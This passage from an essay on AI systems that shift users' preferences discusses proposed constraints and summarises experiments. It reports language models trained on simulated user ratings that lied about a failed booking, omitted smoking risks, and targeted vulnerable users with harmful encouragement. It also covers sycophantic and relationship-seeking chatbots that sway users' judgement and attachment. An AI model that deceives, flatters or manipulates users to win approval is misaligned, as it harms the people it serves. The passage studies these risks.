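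The baseline is hard to specify for anyone who already lives with such systems. If the robot stopped choosing programmes, another company's recommender might take over, and a person who has relied on an assistant for years would not return to the life they had before it. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would have done. The choice of baseline decides much of the moral question, because an opera course is a large influence compared with a blank screen but no influence compared with a music teacher who would have led the person to opera anyway.

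Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or the effects of discrimination. A system that helped a gambler stop would depart from that baseline as much as one that led someone else to start.

Designers can't observe the baseline for a person who uses the system, either. They can withhold the system from a randomly chosen control group, but this gives only an average. It doesn't show whether a particular user whose preferences moved from A to B would have moved anyway.

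### Limits on size and speed

Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a problem of steering how preferences develop. Their system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over a whole trajectory, subject to several constraints. The model separates the person's beliefs from their preferences, and the system's actions from the way designers have it present information, frame options and ask questions. In this model, the wording of a query helps determine the person's next θ.

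One constraint, *bounded influence*, limits how far the system may move someone. At each time t, it measures the distance d between the average preferences expected under the policy π and under a baseline π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget, and Δ(t) must never exceed a maximum at any single step.

In the example, the values change from 6 and 4 to 2 and 9. If d adds up the differences, the distance is 4 + 5 = 9. The change lasts for fifteen evenings, so it uses 135 points of the budget. If the robot showed B on evenings 11 to 15 instead, the new values would last for only five evenings and use 45 points. A longer-lasting change therefore uses more of the budget, although lasting change is usually the purpose of education.

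Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each step as a limit on speed, but as written it restricts how far the person's preferences can be from the baseline at each moment. With a maximum of 5, a system could shift someone's preferences by 5 overnight, but not by 9 over ten years. To restrict speed, a designer would need to limit how much Δ(t) grows from one step to the next.

Because the formula compares averages, opposite effects can cancel out, as they can in unriggable learning processes. If a system has an even chance of pushing someone strongly towards A or equally strongly towards B, the average doesn't change and Δ(t) is zero. A designer could avoid this problem by comparing whole probability distributions, as the definition of influence by Carroll and colleagues does.

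Measuring how much a person has changed cannot show whether the change is good. Learning to read, for example, alters a person's life far more than acquiring a mild gambling habit, though it is usually the better change. Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and where to set the limits.

Another of their constraints, *epistemic integrity*, requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. Conspiracy videos would fail this test, and an honest opera course would pass. However, a system can create a craving without saying anything false, and it can enforce the rule only if it is right about the facts itself.

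### Asking people how they want to change

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy exercise or not wanting to become someone who gambles. Alice had one when she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests. Before it starts, a robot could ask whether the person would like to become an opera lover. A DR-MDP can represent the answer only indirectly, through the reward for the action that causes the change, such as Bob's −100. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions directly score changes from one θ to another.

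But meta-preferences can change too. Before the change, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and afterwards he wants it to always show them, even if he later stops believing them. Choosing between these meta-preferences raises the same problem as choosing between his original and changed preferences. People may also be poor judges of a taste they have never had. And since the wording of a question affects answers about coffee routes, it could easily affect answers about who someone wants to become.

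Kanwal and Tran call all their constraints on what a system may do to a person "meta-preferences". One of them, *reflective endorsement*, judges the whole trajectory by the person's preferences at the end, θ_T, and forbids policies that the person would then wish had gone differently. This protects people from pleasures they will regret. But someone whom the system has thoroughly converted has no regrets, so the test has the same flaw as final reward. Another constraint, *inner coherence*, limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It has a similar weakness, because a system could end a conflict by eroding the value that stood in the way.

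Kanwal and Tran apply the constraints together, which helps because a system that manufactured someone's approval would still have to stay within the limits on influence and false beliefs. A designer could go further and require both consent before the change and endorsement after it. This would allow an opera course that someone had signed up for and forbid what Alice's assistant did to her. It would also forbid any improvement that people resist at first and are later grateful for, such as giving up a drug. I think no rule based only on the person's own judgements can allow such improvements and still exclude a skilful manipulator, because in both cases the person objects beforehand and approves afterwards.

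Kanwal and Tran think a system should keep a person's options open when it can't tell what the person wants or when the person has conflicting preferences. They also think the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. A robot that sorts the recycling can probably keep treating its owner's preferences as fixed.

### What happened with simulated users

This matters in practice only if real systems change people. People may approve of a system because it is useful, so their approval alone doesn't show that it distorted their answers or changed their preferences.

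The early evidence came from simulations, first of recommender systems and then of chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users gave the model poor ratings when it admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

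In another setting, the simulated users were considering something harmful, such as starting to smoke. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made the harmful choice much more common. This is similar to how a robot with real-time reward leads someone towards B, although Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic.

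One experiment used conversations that resembled therapy, in which only some users were set up to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often found the trained models no worse than before. Adding safety training or filtering the conversations with another model helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

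These experiments show that training on ratings can produce a model that wins approval while harming the user. The booking case is also a clear example of answer distortion, because the user gives a thumbs-up for a ticket that doesn't exist. The experiments involved no real users, so they can't show whether such a model would change anyone's preferences or how many people would reward it.

### Flattery and judgement

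Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment from before chatbots in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users and shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook read less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The second experiment is unusual because it compared people with and without the system, as the definitions of influence above require. But it measured the effect of the whole platform, not just the effect of training it on users' responses.

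For current language models, most of the evidence concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Their 2025 preprint of the same title describes two experiments with 1,604 participants in detail, and reports how the models replied to 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

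In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers made the model about as sycophantic as commercial models for some participants and non-sycophantic for the others. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

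| Difference between the sycophantic and the other version | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The same replies that altered their judgement of the conflict also made them approve of the model more. If developers trained a model on these ratings, they would be rewarding sycophancy.

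Whether preferences changed is less clear. Someone who decides that the quarrel was the other person's fault may value the friendship as much as before but see no reason to apologise. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. Both groups talked to an AI model or read its reply, so the difference between them could arise because the sycophantic version made people surer of themselves, because the other version made them doubt themselves, or both.

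Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used people's initial leanings as the baseline and reached a more reassuring result. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice on average moved people away from those leanings, although most of the experts surveyed had predicted otherwise. The model was measurably sycophantic, in that it used flattering language and gave more reasons for the option the user already favoured. But the information in its advice usually had a larger effect.

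When Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, its advice influenced people less. This fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a flattering model leaves people surer they were right than a critical one does. But Schwardmann's participants, unlike Cheng's, didn't prefer greater sycophancy. The difference may depend on the subject, since people may enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel with a friend but have less use for flattery in an economic decision. Neither study shows a lasting change in what people want, and most people would welcome good information that changes their decision.

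### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence of preference change comes from a longer experiment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to the AI model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. At one end of the scale, it joked, disclosed things about itself and claimed feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings and to either emotional or political topics.

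In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But the difference in attachment grew. Over the month, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended. At the end, they also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points after the researchers adjusted for each person's answer at the start. Among a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version made no significant difference to this interest a month later.

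Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern (p = 0.025). Four weeks with the relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Because participants' enjoyment, desire to continue and well-being did not change in the same way, it is hard to say which of them a DR-MDP should use as the person's reward.

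The measure of future interest is a stated intention, so it could partly reflect a change in what people say. The researchers therefore also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Across all versions, 44% did, but the relationship-seeking and cold groups did not differ significantly on average. The main comparison is between warm and cold versions, so some of the difference in stated interest may come from the cold versions putting people off. People who talked to an AI for a month reported more interest in future companionship than those who had one conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups.

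Kirk and colleagues set the model's relationship-seeking behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human ratings produces it. But they did find that this behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and that the typical 2025 model was fairly close to the setting with the strongest effects on attachment.

Developers usually collect ratings after a single interaction, when a friendly model has its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will approve of the behaviour later. Collecting ratings for longer would reduce the error, but might not change which model people rate higher. Averaged over the whole month, people still rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging, even as they came to feel less understood by the AI.
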